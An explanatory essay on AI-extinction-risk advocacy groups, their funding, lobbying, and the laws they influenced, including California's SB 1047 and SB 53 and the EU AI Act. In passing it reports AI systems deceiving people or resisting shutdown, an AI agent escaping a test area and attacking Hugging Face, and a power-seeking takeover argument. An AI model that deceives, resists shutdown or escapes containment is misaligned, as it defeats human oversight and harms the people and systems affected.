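# Does political campaigning by AI-risk groups help or backfire?

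## Who campaigns about AI extinction risk, and what would count as backfiring?

AI-risk groups are organisations that campaign mainly because they think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Most are small non-profits in the United States and Britain. They brief legislators, help draft bills, publish open letters, buy advertisements and hold protests. Supporters think this work brings binding rules sooner. Critics, some of whom also fear extinction, think it may backfire by creating opposition that would not otherwise exist, concentrating power in a few companies, or convincing governments that AI is a weapon they should race to build.

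The fear rests on an argument about losing control of AI, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out in six steps taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals on their own. There will be strong incentives to build them. Systems whose goals match people's will be much harder to build than faulty ones that still look good enough to use. Some of the faulty systems will seek power over people, since power helps with almost any goal. This will continue until humanity has lost all control. That loss will be a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. Thorstad is unpersuaded. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the groups, does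 not share his doubts. MIRI (2025) warns that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields) with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

### What the groups ask for

Some of the groups want companies to disclose and test more. Encode, a small team that works in Washington and several state capitals, campaigns for laws requiring developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to publish their safety measures, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. It claims part of the credit for such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which the former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, wants a US framework that protects the public without stopping innovation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a research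 charity's political arm, says it aims to keep American leadership in AI while guarding against national security threats.

None of these three groups puts extinction first when it describes itself publicly, and Encode lists loss of human control alongside bioweapons and harm to children. They fit the definition of an AI-risk group only loosely, but they are relevant partly because of who funds them and why. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, a grant notice for $3 million over two years, lists the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

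Other groups want development to stop. PauseAI, a network of volunteers in more than 15 countries, demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write on the group's behalf that they chose the pause because a movement needs a single clear demand, and that they would replace it if they found a better instrument. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence and has campaigned on no other harm from AI since the end of 2024. MIRI did technical research until about 2022 and then turned to warning about AI risk. Its governance team has drafted a treaty, presented by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial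 Superintelligence*, that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep the AI applications they already have. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the best-known open letters, has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Who pays for them

The Future of Life Institute is by far the richest of the groups that publish accounts. According to its *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has given it far more than any other donor. The institute refuses money from AI companies and governments. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 had a $6 million target but raised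 just over $1.8 million, plus a matching grant of $1.6 million.

That grant came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, certificates for data centres and off-switches. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, and Encode names both that institute and his fund among its backers. Encode takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives of leading AI companies. A few donors therefore fund groups with quite different demands. Adding up the groups' budgets would count some money twice, because one group's grants are another's income.

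PauseAI has operated on far less, under $600,000 in total since 2023. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, it had enough money to last until October 2026. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025 and has asked donors for $50 million a year. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, it estimates that this budget would give roughly a one-in-ten chance of a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI).

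The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the Secure AI Project, which works on state laws, does not name its donors. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, highlights the years the project's head spent at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz.

AI companies also take part in this campaigning. Anthropic builds frontier models and would have to obey any rules on them. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that favours more transparency, according to the Wikipedia article *Public First Action*. By December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI. Safety experts replied that the law would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts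 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to test its arguments as hard as those of companies that want fewer rules, though it does not make Anthropic wrong.

### Inside lobbying, outside lobbying and elections

Inside lobbying is direct work on officials and legislators, such as briefings, draft bills and testimony. For years it was most of what the field did, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and many sympathisers took jobs in government or AI companies. Some groups hire professional lobbyists. Legis1, which tracks lobbying in Washington, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026. ControlAI does its own lobbying. In Britain, about three of its staff started with no contacts and had persuaded 125 members of the UK and devolved parliaments to sign a statement on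 extinction risk by May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025.

Most of ControlAI's signatories do not make policy, which is the job of ministers. Over roughly the period of the British campaign, lgonza found about one recorded meeting between a minister and ControlAI, and at least 530 between ministers and the AI industry or its allies.

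Outside lobbying puts pressure on lawmakers through the public, by means such as letters, books, advertisements and protests. ControlAI's supporters have sent more than 200,000 messages to their lawmakers. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. Inside and outside lobbying depend on each other. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the organisers and asked them for more public support, which even a better briefing could not have provided.

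Election spending is newer. A US political action committee (PAC) may give limited sums to candidates, while a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with them. According to Fortune (2025), the pro-industry network Leading the Future hopes to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency firms used to help unseat a senator sceptical of the industry in 2024. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Meta has also launched super PACs. Public First Action and some smaller committees are on the other side. One of these, Americans for Responsible Innovation's ARI PAC (2026), filed accounts with the election regulator before New York's June primary.

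### From the open letters to the 2026 elections

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter whose signers want a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: AI scientists and company heads sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
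- 2024: the European Union passes its AI Act.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million, by Transformer's account.
- September 2025: MIRI's leaders publish the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; a few activists go on hunger strike outside AI companies.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute gathers signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence.
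- March 2026: unions and religious bodies join AI-risk groups in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
- March 2026: a former Trump aide starts a second $100 million pro-AI effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026).
- July 2026: more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petition the US government for a way to "deliberately pace" development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
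- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning that draws over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- Autumn 2026: campaigners collect signatures for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, among them Food & Water Watch's *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.
- 3 November 2026: Americans elect a new Congress.

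### Backlash and backfire

Backlash is opposition that a campaign provokes, whatever the final result. A campaign backfires if the net result is worse, by its own aims, than if it had not happened. People often use the two words interchangeably, which confuses much of the argument about AI politics.

A campaign can meet backlash without backfiring. If a push for safety audits frightens companies into funding a super PAC, but the audit law still passes and survives, the campaigners have gained more than they lost. A campaign can also backfire without backlash, if the people it warns take the danger seriously and respond by building the technology themselves. One commenter on ControlAI's funding appeal argued that early warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments might react in the same way.

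What counts as backfiring "by the campaign's own aims" varies because campaigns have different aims. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans is a success for Encode. ControlAI holds that weak, unfocused policies do not prevent superintelligence, so it could count the same law as a loss if it used up the political will to do more.

A campaign can have real wins and still do net harm. As an invented example, suppose campaigners value a good safety law at 10 units and a law that bars regulation at minus 20. Their campaign raises the chance of the good law by 6 percentage points and the chance of the bad one by 4. The expected gain is 0.6 units and the expected loss is 0.8, a net loss of 0.2.

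Expected gain: 0.06 × 10 = 0.6

Expected loss: 0.04 × 20 = 0.8

Net effect: 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

The campaign backfires even though it does more to help the good law than the bad one. This result also depends on how harmful the bad law is judged to be. If the bad law did 15 units of harm, the campaign's gain and loss would cancel, and at 12 units the campaign would be worth having. Two people who agree about the campaign's political effects can therefore disagree about whether it backfires.

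### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the campaign, and nobody can observe it. In the invented example, the campaign might raise the good law's chance of passing from 20% to 26% and the bad law's from 10% to 14%. In a hundred runs of history with the campaign, neither law would pass in at least 60, leaving little visible effect. The good law would pass in 26 and the campaigners would take credit, but in 20 of those it would have passed anyway (assuming the campaign never sinks a good law that would otherwise have passed). Likewise, the campaigners would be blamed when the bad law passed in 14 runs, though it would have passed anyway in 10 of them. We observe only one run of history, so we can hardly tell from the outcome whether a campaign helps or harms.

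Real events also happen together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In its autumn 2026 updates, MIRI says AI is getting new attention because of Coxon's resignation, calls from company heads and employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. If Congress acts, any of these could have contributed, as could MIRI's own two decades of warnings.

Judging a campaign also requires choosing what to compare it with. In the LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one commenter relayed the worry that more skilful political actors will take over whatever public will the campaigners create, and that companies might end up running a sham regulator that blocks only their rivals. Another replied that any case against campaigning must show it to be worse than doing nothing or than some other plausible plan.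 A campaign that achieves less than another plan would have with the same money is a poor use of that money, but it has backfired only if doing nothing would have been better.

Four kinds of evidence can help show what would have happened without a campaign. The most direct is a record of how a decision was made, drawn from drafts, votes, meetings and the accounts of those involved. In March 2026, for instance, British MPs tabled an amendment on emergency powers to shut down AI systems, and ControlAI had contributed to the wording. This shows that ControlAI had access, but not whether the MPs would have acted without its involvement. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May.

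Polls can show whether opinion shifted, but a shift after a campaign may come from the news. They also tend to measure people's opinions better than salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Experiments address the first problem by showing a message to a randomly chosen group and not to the other participants. This makes the cause clear, but the effect measured is usually a change in survey answers, which are only distantly related to votes in a legislature.

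Historical comparisons cover whole campaigns, including their late and unintended results. lgonza compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and found it among the fastest at signing up parliamentarians. It signed up 125 in sixteen months, while Zero Hour, a climate group, signed up 246 in five and a half years. But lgonza picked well-known and relatively successful campaigns, and compared signatures, not laws. lgonza also belongs to a community that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest the article discloses. The measures ControlAI describes, such as lawmakers who sign and public declarations after a briefing, all count support, so a group could do well on every one of them while the number of its opponents grew faster.

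## How could small groups speed up AI regulation?

Small groups have most to offer where legislators know little about a subject and have no time to learn it. Supporters of AI-risk lobbying think AI is such a subject. They argue that a briefing gives legislators new information and a proposal that is ready to use, and that a few of the people briefed become champions, who raise the matter in debates and put their names to bills. Years may pass before an AI system does something alarming and other legislators want to act, but the champions will already have a bill, so rules could arrive sooner than they would have without the group.

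### How much time do legislators have?

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025. Its director tried to estimate how much attention one proposal is likely to get. He imagined a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy. Each area has about 20 topics, such as AI, and each topic has about 25 competing proposals.

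3,000 hours ÷ 6 areas = 500 hours per area

500 hours ÷ 20 topics = 25 hours for AI

25 hours ÷ 25 proposals = 1 hour per proposal

He then cut the hour to 20 or 30 minutes to allow for interruptions. All the inputs are guesses. A former colleague later misquoted the 20 to 30 minutes as the total time a staffer has for AI, but the same calculation puts that total at 25 hours a year.

The director's experiences in Washington are better evidence than his arithmetic. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes the director's account of meeting at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, had similar experiences. Many of the parliamentarians did not know that when an AI system deceives people or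 resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

The director also estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. A colleague put the ratio nearer five to one. The director thought this balance was backwards because the main obstacle is that companies profit from taking risks, which more research will not change. According to figures repeated by García Martínez, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, though they work on all of the companies' business, not only AI.

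### Lobbying as help to allies

In 2006 the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that much lobbying is practical help for legislators, though people often think of it as persuasion or an exchange of money for votes. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has limited time and staff, so work on one issue takes effort away from the others. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and advice on likely votes reduces the effort needed to make progress on an issue. The office gets more done, but the legislator's opinions stay the same. Lobbyists should therefore concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, because a legislator who doesn't want a bill has no use for help with it.

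In the model, a group with three or four staff could matter because a ready-made bill is most valuable to a legislator who has few staff and faces a difficult subject. British MPs typically have teams of two to five people. But on a new issue, hardly any legislators are allies yet, so somebody must first persuade them, and the model leaves out persuasion. Companies can also give the same kind of help to their own allies, and can afford far more of it.

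The Center for AI Policy tried both to persuade lawmakers and to help them write legislation. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff. It drafted a model law that would have required licences and independent audits for advanced AI, and it got its edits into three draft bills. A former staff member has admitted that nobody really knows what this achieved.

The same person says the money ran out partly because the group had hired too quickly and two members of its founding team had left early amid disagreements about direction. He adds that funders were wary of advocacy in general, because clumsy lobbying can turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, while failed research usually wastes only money. He guesses that between 1% and 15% of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy.

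### Policy windows

In 1984 another political scientist, John Kingdon, explained why a proposal can lie unused for years and then suddenly pass. He described three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals developed by specialists, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and who holds office. Big changes tend to happen when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or a change of government can open one, and it usually closes soon. People he called policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whichever problem has just drawn attention.

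The Center for AI Policy took much the same approach. It asked Congress to pass its bill immediately but did not expect that to happen. It mainly wanted to have the text and contacts ready for a crisis.

In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, argued that political will had become the main bottleneck, since companies and governments were not using even the safety measures they already knew about. He also thought officials would see an incident as a warning about losing control of AI only if someone had already told them what such a warning would look like. His evidence was his own experience after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The ministerial advisers he met took cyberattacks more seriously but went no further, and he was still asked whether it was all hype.

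He also searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact phrases about a threat to humanity's existence, and found them in fewer than 1%. A reader pointed out that about 7% raised loss of control in some form. The result therefore depends heavily on the search wording, though the subject was rare on either count.

Waiting for an incident could also mean acting too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He works for MIRI, which wants such restraint. He argues that rules on AI development depend on watching the large clusters of chips that train frontier models, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. He cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a model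 that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years. At the fast end, it would need fewer than 170 after one year. Inspectors could easily miss a cluster that small. A dangerous model, once trained, is also easy to copy and can run on a few chips. Barnett therefore recommends acting early to keep the option of restraint open, and he considers the downside small.

### What would more political effort be worth?

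The head of CeSIA drew on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, of the risk of an AI takeover under several levels of safety effort. At the lowest level, which is close to today's world, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and Greenblatt puts the risk at about 45%. At the highest, a strong international agreement slows development, and he put the risk at about 7%, which is 84% lower. He has since raised the 7% figure to about 19%, which makes the reduction 58%.

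Both sets of figures are one researcher's guesses, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. They also compare whole scenarios, so a campaigner would still need to know how much a briefing raises the chance of moving from one scenario to another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, puts even less value on partial success. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the same disaster, because other companies would buy the chips and carry on. Closing one coal power station, by contrast, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He thinks only a worldwide ban on AI research would work, with military force as a last resort. On this view, most of the laws that small groups can realistically win are worth very little unless they lead to such a ban.

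Yudkowsky thinks it plausible, but not certain, that one of his conversations shaped a bill. He told the politicians behind a proposed national halt to new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar rules.

In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Kuperman accepts Yudkowsky's aim but doubts that politicians will pursue it just because somebody has explained the danger. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, yet it is still illegal under federal law. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, yet regulators banned chrysotile, one of its main types, only in 2024. Kuperman concludes that Congress acts reliably only when its members fear losing their seats. If so, briefings can lead a member to champion a bill but can't secure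 the votes to pass it.

Kuperman proposed that the donor Dustin Moskovitz run for president. One commenter objected that a plan with a 10% chance of persuading whoever wins is better than one with a 1% chance of electing a sympathiser. Kuperman replied that campaigners could do both, and that politicians would not listen until they saw that voters cared.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI's work in the British parliaments is the best-documented attempt to recruit political allies where a group had none. By May 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. The signers made up 8.9% of the country's parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. lgonza doesn't say how many of them ControlAI contacted, but if it wrote to all of them, about one in nine agreed to meet.

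Of the 140 first briefings that García Martínez gave up to February 2026, 126 included the politicians themselves and 14 were with staff alone. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

About 48.5% of the people who took a meeting and did not already support the campaign signed afterward. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such people, that rate would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The others signed by email or before their meeting started. The rate also applies only to people who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation.

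CeSIA's head expects a single half-hour meeting to change almost nothing in an official's thinking. This is compatible with ControlAI's results if signing takes only a small change of mind. The text on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page makes three points:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
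- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

Signers endorse the statement's claim about security, but on extinction they only acknowledge what experts have said. They do not promise to vote for any bill, and the statement does not mention a ban. They take some political risk, because ControlAI shows supporters' names and faces on its website. The regulation they ask for would also be a real change because, according to the House of Lords Library, Britain's existing principles on loss of control are non-statutory.

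ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, where one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says this work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where people from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified.

Legislators who knew about the problem did not always know what they could do about it. One interrupted García Martínez to ask, and she now brings up practical steps earlier. Some supporters have since gone well beyond the statement. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had earlier worked with ControlAI on the shutdown amendment, introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10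 says no*). The milder statement had 93 Westminster signatures in May, which suggests that the demand for a ban did not put off most of ControlAI's allies, though the two lists may not contain the same people.

In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords and is a member there, complained that she had to scroll a long way through the news to find the story. By September the campaign had champions, a bill and a recent example of the danger, but the government said it did not support the bill. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a bill, and such bills seldom become law without government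 support. In Kingdon's terms, the campaign had a problem and a proposal but lacked favourable political conditions.

### Can campaigns win rules that miss the point?

Mikhail Samin, who shares the fear of extinction, thinks some lobbying makes matters worse by hiding that fear. In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, he imagines campaigners who persuade a government to act on smaller problems, such as users tricking an AI system into giving dangerous answers, or AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies solve those problems at great expense and comply with the law, but they keep building more powerful systems until one kills everyone, slightly later than it would have otherwise.

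To get stricter rules later, the campaigners would have to persuade legislators that their real concern had always been a different danger, and then seek changes to a law that other people had supported for its stated purpose. This is a risk of the method Kingdon described, in which people attach a prepared solution to whatever problem is in the news.

Some groups avoid naming specific AI risks to officials. According to CeSIA's head, about ten organisations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission.

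One commenter replied to Samin that campaigners can press for modest rules, mentioning extinction when it helps, and that such rules would give them more time and contacts. Another commenter thought that even flawed rules would establish AI as a dangerous industry that needs oversight. He supposed an 80% chance that AI develops slowly enough for gradual regulation to be viable. Gradual regulation would then succeed half the time, and it would always fail if AI developed faster. That gives a 40% chance of survival (0.8 × 0.5), compared with 5% for an ambitious plan that is equally likely to succeed at any speed. He made up these numbers to illustrate his reasoning, and anyone who expects AI to develop suddenly would choose different ones.

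Samin's answer was that a group with a good reputation on, say, biological weapons loses little by talking about extinction too. ControlAI's experience supports him. According to García Martínez, the staffers and MPs who first saw the group's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, recalls other advisers who mentioned "downside risks" and recommended focusing on current issues. He says the 112 supporters ControlAI had by then prove them wrong. Their signatures show that frankness can win support, but it may also have done harm.

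Samin has since added two notes saying that his views have changed, though he still thinks the post is useful. The post also warned that officials would pay much more attention to claims about what AI can do than to claims about its dangers. Berger's description of success gives some reason to take this warning seriously, even when campaigners are frank. She told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities".

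## Which laws and decisions can be credited to the campaigns?

AI-risk groups have their strongest claim to credit in California, where they sponsored two bills and the second became law. Elsewhere they were usually one of several forces pushing for the same outcome. In the largest fight, over whether the federal government may stop states from regulating AI, child-safety groups and state politicians probably had more influence.

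### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people use them for, such as hiring or policing. It mostly left out models with no set purpose, like those behind today's chatbots. The Future of Life Institute told the Commission that year that this was a gap. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the council of member governments, proposed duties for general-purpose systems, and the governments agreed on a version that December. All of this happened before the institute's open letter, and France made its proposal six months before ChatGPT appeared.

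In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply to the letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared its main concern, and they promised rules for very powerful AI. The proposed binding rules for the underlying models faced their hardest test in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral had lobbied against the binding rules. AI-risk groups fought the change, but so did other civil society groups, and Parliament's negotiators, who could veto it, refused to accept it.

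The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

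Some rules for these models would very likely exist without the campaigns, since governments had started on them early and ChatGPT made them hard to avoid. Publishers and artists did more than the campaigns to bring about the copyright duties. The groups' influence is most plausible in the upper level and in the code of practice that companies may sign to show they comply. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess.

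### The Bletchley summit and the British institute

Britain moved much faster and chose measures that are not legally binding. In March 2023 the government published a plan for AI that proposed no new law. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the joint statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. Six days later the three company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The following week Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety.

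That order of events makes it hard to separate the campaigners' influence from the companies'. Sunak heard the warning from both within a week, and he also wanted Britain to have a leading role in a new industry. The government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. It would probably have spent the money anyway, but perhaps on other things. Its pick to lead the taskforce was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just written in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI".

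At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The people who feared extinction therefore shaped what the summit was about. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies agree to share but cannot stop a release. Labour later promised binding rules, and ControlAI's signatories ask the government to keep that promise.

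### SB 1047

In California an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it to pass. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which is better known for its work on guaranteed incomes.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. In the version that reached the governor, a developer had to:

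- write a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year;
- be able to shut down the model and any copies under its control;
- keep back a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

If a developer broke these rules and somebody was harmed, or was about to be, the state's attorney general could sue. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million.

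OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The amendments dropped a proposed state regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public false confidence because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

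### SB 53 and the laws that copied it

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers publish more about their safety work and report incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Encode and the guaranteed-income group, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

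SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing a dangerous model, and its yearly audits. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a hundredth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation on the $1 billion model above.

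Most of the big developers had already promised to publish such plans, so the law's main effect is to make it harder for them to stop. It does little to improve the plans' quality. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a lawyer who describes himself as "an AI safety guy" points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a bare framework written in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. He still thinks light regulation was the right choice.

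New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul at first wanted to replace most of the text with California's. She signed the bill in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to drop the release ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027.

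Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that adds outside audits. Bullock expects problems with these audits. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the state cannot write detailed rules about who qualifies, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding.

Without the campaigns, probably no one would have written these laws. Legislators in many states were working on AI, but mainly on deepfakes, discrimination and children's use of chatbots. Encode worked on all three laws, and their transparency sections are nearly identical. Each law also went to a governor who could insist on a weaker text, and the governors of California and New York did so.

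### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. When a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, it is called preemption. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for preemption in the Senate, argued that state regulation would slow the market's growth. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

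AI-risk groups were a small part of the coalition that campaigned against the moratorium. According to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators protested. Quinlan interviewed a civil rights advocate who listed the opponents as state legislators and groups focused on children's safety, consumers, civil rights and states' rights, but did not mention groups worried about extinction.

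The moratorium would probably have failed even without AI-risk groups. Days before the lopsided vote, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, for a five-year version with exceptions. She abandoned it because she thought it still exposed children, musicians and conservatives to technology companies, and the clause then lost its remaining support. The moratorium threatened a Tennessee law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Populist Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley were hostile to the big technology companies for their own reasons.

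Blackburn did not oppose preemption in principle. That December she proposed a federal law, and her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects "AI amnesty" while calling for a single national rulebook. The coalition agreed that Congress should not block state laws without offering something in return, which left members free to accept preemption as part of a deal.

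### The executive order and its aftermath

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to pass AI preemption, this time through the annual defence bill. President Trump urged them on, complaining of "woke AI" and warning that China would catch up. The opposition returned at once. The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) attacked the plan over scams, energy bills and child deaths, without raising human extinction. By early December the leaders had given up on using the defence bill to pass preemption.

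Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Broadband Breakfast article *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute that followed in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, responded each time that the administration had no power to override state AI laws.

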